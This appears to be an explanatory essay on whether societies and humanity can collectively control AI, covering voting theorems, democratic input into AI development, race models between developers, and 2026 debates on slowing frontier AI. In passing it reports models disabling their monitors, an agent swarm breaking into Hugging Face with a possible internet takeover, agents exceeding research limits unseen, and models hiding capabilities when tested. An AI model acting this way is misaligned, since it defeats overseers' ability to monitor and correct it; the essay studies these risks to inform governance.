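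Capacity is unusual because it grows with scale. One person has little, and can lose some of it by relying on AI. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems after researchers removed it without warning, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. Humanity has far more capacity, and it has been resilient because its many institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Some of that independence may be disappearing. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software, so one fault could affect thousands of organisations at once.

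Variety also conflicts with the need for everyone to work toward similar goals. A delivery company uses bonuses and rules to align its drivers with its goals, but each rule leaves them less freedom to deal with a blocked road. A world government strong enough to align every state and company would meet the fourth condition very well, but it would remove much of the independence that protects humanity from a single large mistake.

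None of this makes control impossible, since controlling a whole doesn't require controlling every part. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock without directing each sheep. The comparison suits a government better than it suits humanity, because humanity would have to be both the shepherd and the flock.

### Three commissioners and one model

Even a small group with an office, a chairperson and clear rules can lack a single will. Suppose three commissioners must decide whether a company may release a model, and the law allows release only if the model is both safe and needed.

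| | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commissioner B | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A majority of the commissioners think the model is safe, and a majority think it is needed. By law, a model that is both safe and needed qualifies for release, but a majority oppose releasing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma: the commission's majority judgments are inconsistent even though each commissioner's own judgments are consistent.

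An AI system built to obey the commission would receive conflicting orders. The votes on safety and need imply that it should publish the model, but the vote on release implies that it should withhold it. Corrigibility doesn't help, because the system would follow either order but can't follow both.

The gap can be much wider than one vote. For example, 100 citizens might judge a model by three requirements for release: it must be safe, needed and affordable. Twenty think it fails only on safety, another twenty only on need, another twenty only on cost, and the other forty think it meets all three. Each requirement wins by 80 votes to 20, but 60 of the 100 citizens oppose release. Whoever chooses whether the citizens vote on the requirements or on the release therefore also decides the outcome.

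### What the voting theorems rule out

Voting can also go wrong when people simply rank the options. Suppose a legislature has three parties of equal size and must choose among three policies for a new kind of AI system. From best to worst, the first party ranks them ban, licensing, open sale. The second ranks them licensing, open sale, ban, and the third ranks them open sale, ban, licensing. Two of the three parties then prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to open sale, and two prefer open sale to a ban. Every policy loses to another, so a chair who controls the order of the votes can get any of the three.

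In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting rule removes this kind of trouble altogether. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the theorem for AI researchers. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. It would be reasonable to ask four things of the rule:

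- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- The group's ranking is complete and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, a rule under which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfies all four. Accepting an occasional circle doesn't help much. *Classification aggregation* (2026) cites a result by Gil Kalai that if a rule treats all the options alike and very rarely produces circles when voters' rankings are random, it must be close to a dictatorship.

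The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a rule picks one winner from three or more possible winners and is not a dictatorship, some voters will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. For example, suppose 45 legislators vote for open sale, 40 for licensing and 15 for a ban, so open sale wins. If the 15 prefer licensing to open sale, they can vote for licensing instead, and it will win by 55 to 45. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) extends the problem to rules that produce a full ranking. With five or more options and an even number of voters, every such rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated.

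This means that a group has no will, independent of a voting rule, for a system to discover and obey. Somebody has to choose the rule, and different rules can produce different instructions from the same opinions. People may also be tactical in what they tell the system they want.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule can train a model on human feedback while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. This is too strong, because ordinary majority voting treats everyone equally. Arrow proved that any such rule must give up one of his other conditions. The theorem is also a poor argument that humanity in particular cannot be in control, because it applies to any group of two or more and so would also rule out control by company boards and courts.

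Arrow's theorem assumes that a voting rule uses only people's rankings of the options. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that rules with richer information, such as how strongly each person feels, need not be dictatorial. The extra information helps make a rule fairer, but people can exaggerate how strongly they feel.

Developers usually pool the judgements of many paid annotators and train a model on the result, which avoids the question of how to combine conflicting views and can give minorities too little weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules for combining views that give people no reason to lie. They assume that each person's welfare is a sum of effects from separate decisions. Under that assumption, two rules qualify: a vote on each decision, and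 a random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and does what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can match the average effect of such a lottery.

This result does not apply to the commissioners, because they care about the release, which depends on both answers together. And although a lottery may be fair over a million small decisions, few people would accept one for a single decision that nobody could undo.

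Both theorems need at least three options. With only two, majority voting treats everyone equally, cannot go round in a circle and gives nobody a reason to lie. "Should this system stop?" is a question with two answers, so a group can hold an off switch together more easily than it can agree on what the system ought to do. (Somebody still has to decide when to put the question.)

### Can a group be an agent?

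In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents even though majorities can contradict themselves. On their view, a group is an agent if it forms reasonably consistent beliefs and goals and acts on them over time. The discursive dilemma shows that a group can't do this by taking a majority vote on every question. It needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority on one question to keep its views consistent as a whole.

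The three commissioners could choose among several procedures. They could vote only on safety and need, and let those answers decide whether the model is released. It would then be released even though two of them oppose it. They could vote only on the release and give no official view on safety or need, which is consistent, but the company would not know what to fix. Or they could vote on all three questions, notice that the answers conflict, and decide which one to change. A commission that follows one of these procedures for years has a policy of its own, which may differ from the views of most of its members.

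A critic can reply that this overlooks the commission's individual members. Commissioner B believes the model is safe but wants to block it. If the commission votes only on safety and need, B can block the release by voting "unsafe". The record will then show that the commission found the model unsafe, although two of its three members privately think it is safe. On this view, it is a mistake to explain the decision by what "the commission" believed, because one member outmanoeuvred another.

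The critic is right about how the vote went, but the decision still has effects, and members who manipulate a procedure are still bound by its result. The company has to make the model safer before it reapplies, and the commission will look foolish if it approves a similar model next month.

This answers the charge of a category mistake for societies. A state has a legislature, courts, a budget and officials, so it can hold a policy and act on it much as a company can. The answer is less complete for humanity, because no procedure turns the views of eight billion people into a policy on AI. But governments built a procedure for protecting the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol. Humanity can perhaps become an agent on one issue at a time, if somebody builds a procedure for each.

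### Putting AI development to a vote

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose building such procedures into AI development. A few people at a company now make most of the important choices. The proposal would open many of these choices to everyone affected, and matches each one to a type of voting mathematicians have already studied.

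| Decision | What people would choose | How their votes would combine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow this use of AI | Tests the system must pass, and the pass marks | An election with several winners for the tests, and the median for each mark |
| Training data | The share of each type of data, and types to exclude | Rules that divide the total fairly, with approval ballots for exclusions |
| Labels on the data | The right label for each item | A vote among annotators, or a record of how they split |
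| Design of the model | One of several workable designs | An election with one winner, or a right to strike out unacceptable designs |
| Values the model learns | A short list of principles | An election with several winners |
| Behaviour in use | The mix of live information sources, and principles for hard cases | Votes in advance, since nobody can hold one for every answer |

When groups set a pass mark together, the method of combining their answers affects whether they gain by exaggerating. Suppose five groups each name the highest error rate they would accept in software that filters job applications, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. The average is 6.2 per cent and the median is 3. If the last group says 50 instead, the average rises to 12.2 but the median stays at 3. Under the median, a group that prefers 20 gains nothing by saying 50, so it may as well be honest. This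 doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because error rates lie on a line and each group prefers values closer to its favourite, which rules out many of the rankings that the theorem allows.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a finished system responds to the public. They write its behaviour as *f*(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one group of people wants, and Y is the system's answer. In many current systems the answer doesn't depend on the Ps, so the formula reduces to *f*(X) = Y, and the system treats everyone equally because nobody has any influence on it.

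For a system that does take the public's wishes into account, an auditor could compare its answers with and without one group's input and count how often taking part left the group worse off. The auditor could also count how often the system gives an answer when everyone prefers another available answer. Over a longer period, a group that makes up a tenth of those affected should be able to influence at least a tenth of the decisions.

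Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework on a real system. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who counts as affected and how much weight each group should have. They want people to settle those questions democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but somebody would have to choose the council. They also expect developers to cite technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public's views on design.

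The biggest gap is power, since the company can run every vote in the table and then ignore the results unless a law compels it to follow them. The formal model leaves the company out of the voting because the company decides what *f* is. The proposal also deals with one system at a time, so a hundred fair votes on a hundred systems would not determine how fast the industry moves, even though Bachmann and colleagues call their subject "collective control of AI". The vote on whether to allow a use comes closest to setting that pace, because people could refuse.

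### Too early to know, too late to change

Even good procedures have to be applied at the right time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the harm is plain, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

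AI makes both halves of the dilemma harder. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions can't keep up with technological change. Companies released generative AI so quickly that many of its risks became apparent only once it was in wide use. The period when control is easy may therefore end before anyone has learned much from it.

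Collingridge thought people could deal with the dilemma by keeping technologies flexible, introducing them in small steps, spreading decisions among many people and limiting the damage from mistakes, so that they could learn as they went. AI offers some chances to do this, because developers replace their models every few months and each replacement gives regulators and buyers a new opportunity to set conditions. But a hospital that has reorganised its work around AI still depends on AI when the next model arrives. A society that wants to keep its options open has to watch for that kind of dependence as well as for faults in the models.

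The dilemma assumes that people could change a technology's path if they acted in time, which technological determinists doubt. In the strongest version of their view, technology follows a path set by science and efficiency, and societies adapt to it. Scholars of the social shaping of technology reply that several designs are usually possible, and that governments, buyers, engineers and protesters influence which one wins. Nuclear power is good evidence for this reply. Germany and France had the same science to draw on, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

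Different national choices about nuclear power show that a society can shape how it uses a technology, but they are weaker evidence that humanity can decide whether the technology exists. A determinist seems right to answer that nuclear power still exists, and that Germany chose only whether to use it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner took a position between the two, arguing that some technologies suit some political arrangements better than others. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) applies this to AI, claiming that training a large language model takes so much computing power that it favours a market with a few large companies. If so, a society that wants AI development spread across many developers is working against that pressure, though the pressure does not fix the outcome and cheaper training methods could weaken it.

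### Did humanity ever control technology?

Chin and colleagues mention Lee's argument that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. The argument is appealing because nobody voted for the steam engine or the smartphone, and most people would struggle to say when they could have refused either.

Some theorists go further and call control over a society a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can disturb a complex system but never command it. They recommend observing how it works and shaping its conditions. But most people would say that a government that reliably gets the results it wants this way is in control, so the disagreement is mainly about what "control" means.

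The Internet Governance Project, a research group, describes the control societies have in a more useful way, distinguishing three orders of control. A person who eats when hungry has first-order control. Second-order control comes from the interaction of many people, as when prices coordinate buyers and sellers whom nobody directs. Public policy is third-order control, in which people act together to change results they dislike. This control is indirect and slow, and it works only where political institutions allow collective action.

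Control doesn't require directing everything. If it did, humanity would never have had control, but neither would a captain in a storm. Governments phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the Internet Governance Project credits treaties and political institutions with keeping nuclear risks under control. These were favourable cases, however, because industry could replace the gases and luck has played some part in avoiding nuclear war. They suggest that humanity's control over technology has been partial and unreliable.

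People can lose control even if they only have part of it. A society that has only ever been able to ban a few products is worse off when it can no longer ban them. People who have never had control can also lose the chance of getting it. A colony that has never governed itself would have reason to object to a treaty that permanently ruled out independence.

### Veto, reversal and steering

Much of the disagreement comes from treating collective control as a single ability, when it can be divided into three degrees. A society has a *veto* if it can stop something before it happens, *reversal* if it can undo something already in use, and *steering* if it can choose among many directions and keep to its choice.

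A veto requires the least agreement. Commissioners B and C agree only that the model should not be released. B thinks it is safe but unnecessary, while C thinks it is necessary but unsafe. Together they can block the release, though they could not agree on what the company should build instead. Countries with very different values can likewise agree to forbid one thing.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance by Maas, finds that bans and red lines have a comparatively good record. The difficulty is specifying the harm precisely enough. A proposal to keep military AI out of nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support, and that use is much easier to define than "dangerous AI".

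It also matters whether every state can veto new AI systems or new rules, because the two vetoes would have opposite effects. A country can refuse to allow a system on its own territory, but if any country can refuse to join a ban, the ban may fail everywhere. International law is closer to giving every state a veto over rules, since treaties generally bind only the states that accept them.

**Reversal** requires a society to keep some of what the technology replaced. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna could go back to hiring people because some still knew how to do the job.

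Kentucky withdrew an automated system that made errors in detecting welfare fraud, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that social work there remained automated and less skilled. Training a new generation of social workers takes years, much longer than cancelling a contract. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists other things that can make a trajectory hard to reverse, including a dominant company, expensive infrastructure and settled routines.

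Society may be able to reverse something it had no chance to veto. The ozone treaty is an example, since the gases had been in use for decades before anyone knew of the damage. That is encouraging for AI, where many harms will also come as a surprise. But although a ban on production gradually reduces the gas in the air, a published model can still be copied for as long as someone keeps the file.

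Steering requires most of what the voting theorems show to be difficult. People have to rank many options, accept a rule that some of them dislike, and keep the policy going after the next election. They also need the power to make companies build things, as well as to stop them. A society that can only veto might keep AI out of weapons and courts but be unable to get companies to work on neglected diseases instead of advertising.

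Full collective control over AI means steering it, which includes setting its direction and pace. No society can do much of that today, and humanity as a whole can do less. But a veto needs far less agreement than steering, so the argument that humanity cannot steer AI is no reason to give up on a veto. Equally, a successful ban does not show that humanity is steering AI.

### Which humans?

The Internet Governance Project is not worried about machines taking over, because "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs". It adds that machines have no purposes of their own and can be switched off. The experiments in which models disabled their monitors make the off switch less reassuring. But even if people can always switch machines off, human control includes control by a dictator.

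Control by humans is therefore a much lower standard than control by all humans. The higher standard has to mean that everyone affected has a real part in a procedure that can change the result, and can use that procedure again after losing. It can't mean that everyone gets what they want, because people want incompatible things.

Arrow's theorem makes it tempting to accept a lower standard of human control, namely control by only a few people. A dictator's preferences are consistent, and no votes need counting. Anyone who wants human control over AI to be quick and coherent therefore has a reason to put fewer people in charge, which makes that control less collective.

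Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues for the opposite direction and describes two levels of democratic control. The weaker level covers only a government's own use of AI. Citizens must be able to find out which systems the government uses, the use must follow laws that voters can influence, and a body independent of the executive must supervise it. The stronger level covers all important uses, including private ones, and would let citizens' assemblies consider whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. Holding developers accountable is not enough for either level, because a developer can answer for every fault in a system that the public never wanted.

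In principle, everyone affected by an activity ought to have a say in it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that this principle has limits, because it is hard to determine who is affected and states are very unlikely to give foreigners the vote. Even people who help develop the technology can be left out. OpenAI's systems relied on workers in Kenya to label "toxic" text, but those workers had no vote in the United States, where the company is based. Kenya's parliament could keep the finished model out of Kenyan ministries, but it had no say over whether anyone built it.

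## If every developer can stop its own systems, who can slow AI down?

If engineers solved every problem of system control, each company that builds advanced AI could stop all its systems. Every copy would stop at once, and the right people would decide when. Any company could then halt its own work in an afternoon. But the industry as a whole might still move faster than anyone in it would like, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

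### Two developers with perfect off switches

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch slows, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for Alder in both cases, and the same holds for Birch, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though neither developer has lost control of its own systems.

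Promises don't help, because a developer that expects its rival to keep a promise does best by breaking its own. Changing the payoffs can help. Suppose customers avoid a company that races alone, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If Birch slows, Alder now does better by slowing too, and neither gains by changing course alone. But both racing is also still stable, since a developer that slows alone gets 1 instead of 2. What Alder should do depends on the chance, p, that Birch will slow:

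- Slowing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Slowing is better if p is above two-thirds. An inspector who can show each developer that the other has slowed would raise p and keep both of them slowing. In the original game, the inspector would be useless, because Alder would race even if it were certain that Birch had slowed.

A fine, by contrast, makes slowing the best choice whatever the other developer does. If somebody fines each racer 1.5 in the original game, a lone racer again gets 2.5, but two racers get only 0.5 each, which is less than the 1 a developer gets by slowing alone. The developers no longer need to trust each other, but somebody must have the power to collect the fine.

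Real companies compete repeatedly, so a developer that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. That threat can sustain cooperation, but it is weak if a company expects this year's lead to be permanent.

### When speed costs safety

The game assumes that racing leaves system control intact. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It has these parts:

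- There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.
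- If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. To win instead, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety level no higher than Δ/e, so that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per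 cent.

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely because they shrink the leader's lead. With μ and e both at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. A larger μ widens the gaps between teams, so the leader can take more care.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can add to the danger, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team an extra reason to cut corners. If the same two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 67.

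Inspections could still help, because Alder needs to know whether Birch is slowing down, and it can learn this without learning how close Birch is to success. An inspector could report on a company's precautions and keep its technical progress secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this approach in their first proposal, which asks laboratories to publish who can stop a system and how long it takes to build and to check one, without revealing what their systems can do.

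The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that lost speed is the only drawback of safety precautions, and that nobody outside the race can intervene. But it does show how a lack of collective control can weaken system control. A team may know how to build a safe machine and still choose not to, because the precautions would make it lose the race.

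### The autumn of 2026

Events in 2026 came close to testing the two-developer game, because the players said publicly that they would prefer a slower race. Early on, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reports. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

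On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed three steps:

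1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right.

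Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders as saying that none of them can slow down alone. Amodei's claim in his essay is narrower. He commits Anthropic to taking the first step whatever others do, and says that limiting the pace of progress requires coordination across the industry. His claim fits the facts better, because companies did slow down alone. In August, for instance, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns.

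Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini challenged the attempt to coordinate by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

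The suit offers little evidence of a deal, since publicly agreeing with an essay is much weaker than committing to a binding plan. But the worry behind it is reasonable. Two bakers who agree to bake less bread have the same payoffs as Alder and Birch, and the law forbids their agreement because it hurts their customers. The table includes only the players' payoffs, so it can't distinguish a joint slowdown from a cartel. They differ only if racing does enough harm to everyone else, and the companies that would profit from the agreement are poor judges of that.

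Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least make them possible. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law to work on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). That is true of precautions inside one company, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

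### Six weeks and three days

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel describing steps that Anthropic had taken by itself. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve future ones.

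The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated what such measures would do to the pace of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for each model, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
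| A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continued, and a company that keeps finding better methods while it waits can make up most of the lost time. The forecasters think their model slightly understates the delay's effect, and they stress that their estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. They also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But even if the effect were five times their estimate, a six-week delay by one leading company would postpone dangerous capabilities by about two weeks at most.

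Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly affect when dangerous systems arrive. A developer that slows alone in the two-developer game is in the same position. The forecast also measures only the pace of development, so it leaves out the value of any work done in those six weeks to secure the model's weights. A reply to StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

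Some critics thought the offer was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the sequel, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

### What the public said

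Like the chief executives, most US adults thought that AI was moving too quickly, according to a poll that the AP-NORC Center published on 8 October (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the poll, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the speed was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. "Human control" could mean system control here, but the question about speed is directly about the trajectory.

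A majority of the public, the heads of the largest laboratories and more than a thousand of their employees all thought AI was advancing too fast. In the two months after the poll, the clearest change in that pace was a delay of a few days. This may seem to show that Americans have no collective control over the pace of AI.

The evidence is weaker than that, partly because people who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast have not said what they would give up to slow it. Two months is also a very short time for a democracy to act. And voters had elected a president, Donald Trump, who opposed a slowdown for fear of helping China, so one could say that the country did set the pace of AI through its choice of president.

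Other answers in the poll make this last reply less convincing. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Competing with China, the president's main reason for speed, ranked below every other goal Ortutay and Sanders list, and somewhat fewer than half of adults called it highly important. Few people thought either party was better at dealing with AI, which makes it hard to vote for a slower pace. A society has a veto only if people can express a widespread wish through a choice on a ballot or a vote in a legislature, and in the autumn of 2026 most Americans had no obvious way to do that.

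### Who would hold the brake?

The state laws that require reports and audits do not set the pace of AI development. Four other kinds of measure would directly affect its course. Each gives someone power, and each works only if people have some control over the AI systems themselves.

| Measure | Who would hold the power | System control that enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pacing | The companies, with outside evaluators watching | Each company can pause its own training and knows what its AI agents are doing |
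| Verified agreements between states | Governments and their inspectors | Each state can have every system on its territory stopped, and inspectors can trust the records they see |
| Limits on computing power | Whoever licenses chips and data centres | Very little for machines in a known building, but systems must not be able to seize computers elsewhere |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and a new federal department | Developers can find out what their systems are able to do and withdraw the forbidden ones |

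Joint pacing is the option companies could start soonest, but it leaves the decision with the people who profit from speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that this comparison leaves out what makes those supervisors effective, which is that a bank that ignores its supervisor faces serious penalties from the government. An evaluator who can only report a broken promise does the inspector's job in the two-developer game but cannot collect a fine.

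*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers this objection by proposing a law that would make evaluators compulsory and impose the waiting period on every leading company. The law would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

A company that promises to slow down also assumes that its systems will do only the research it tells them to do. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face worked on AI research, a company could exceed an agreed limit on the pace of its research without any of its managers knowing. A company therefore needs control over its own systems to keep such an agreement reliably, though that control isn't enough to slow the industry.

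Agreements between states would have to cover countries that distrust one another. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties, which capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

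Rosenbacke and colleagues also draw encouragement from that period, because the two superpowers opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A new training method may be a few pages of text, which a country could hide on a memory stick.

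Limits on computing power are appealing mainly because chips, unlike methods, are physical objects that take up space and use a lot of electricity. A government that can cut the power to a data centre doesn't need the system inside to cooperate. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it would slow the process directly. Such a cap would be hard to enforce because the same chips can switch between running experiments and serving customers within a day, so an inspector would have to know what the chips are being used for as well as how many there are. A cap also becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same computing power.

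Governments already impose this kind of limit on one another. Anthropic wants the United States to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep its export controls while seeking an agreement on safety. Such a limit gives the country that imposes it some control over AI's trajectory, but humanity gains collective control only if the limit also binds that country.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would ban AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objects in its title that the bill would cover systems already in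 use. Earlier proposals for red lines also had trouble defining the harm. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is easier to describe, but as Amodei's second essay points out, AI companies have used their models for years for ordinary tasks such as writing code to filter data. Someone would have to decide where this routine help ends and building better AI begins.

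A ban requires less system control than the other measures in that nobody has to correct a machine that was never built. But it requires more when officials have to tell whether a system has a forbidden trait, because they depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. An American ban would also leave other countries free to continue.

### What slowing down could cost

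The most common objection to a slowdown is that it would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The strength of this objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei estimates that American models are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, using up only part of that lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows, and concludes that the United States should pause AI research now and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits,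 such as cures for diseases, are so great.

The two-developer game also leaves out a benefit of competition. While several companies are close together, none can easily dominate the rest, and customers and governments can switch between them. An agreement to slow down might preserve the companies' current ranking. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya made this complaint on the day the first essay appeared, accusing Amodei of making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Berkowitz's account of the essay mentions nothing that would put Anthropic in charge of its rivals. But the complaint has some merit whatever Amodei intended, because a rule that is expensive to follow is easier for a rich company than for a new one.

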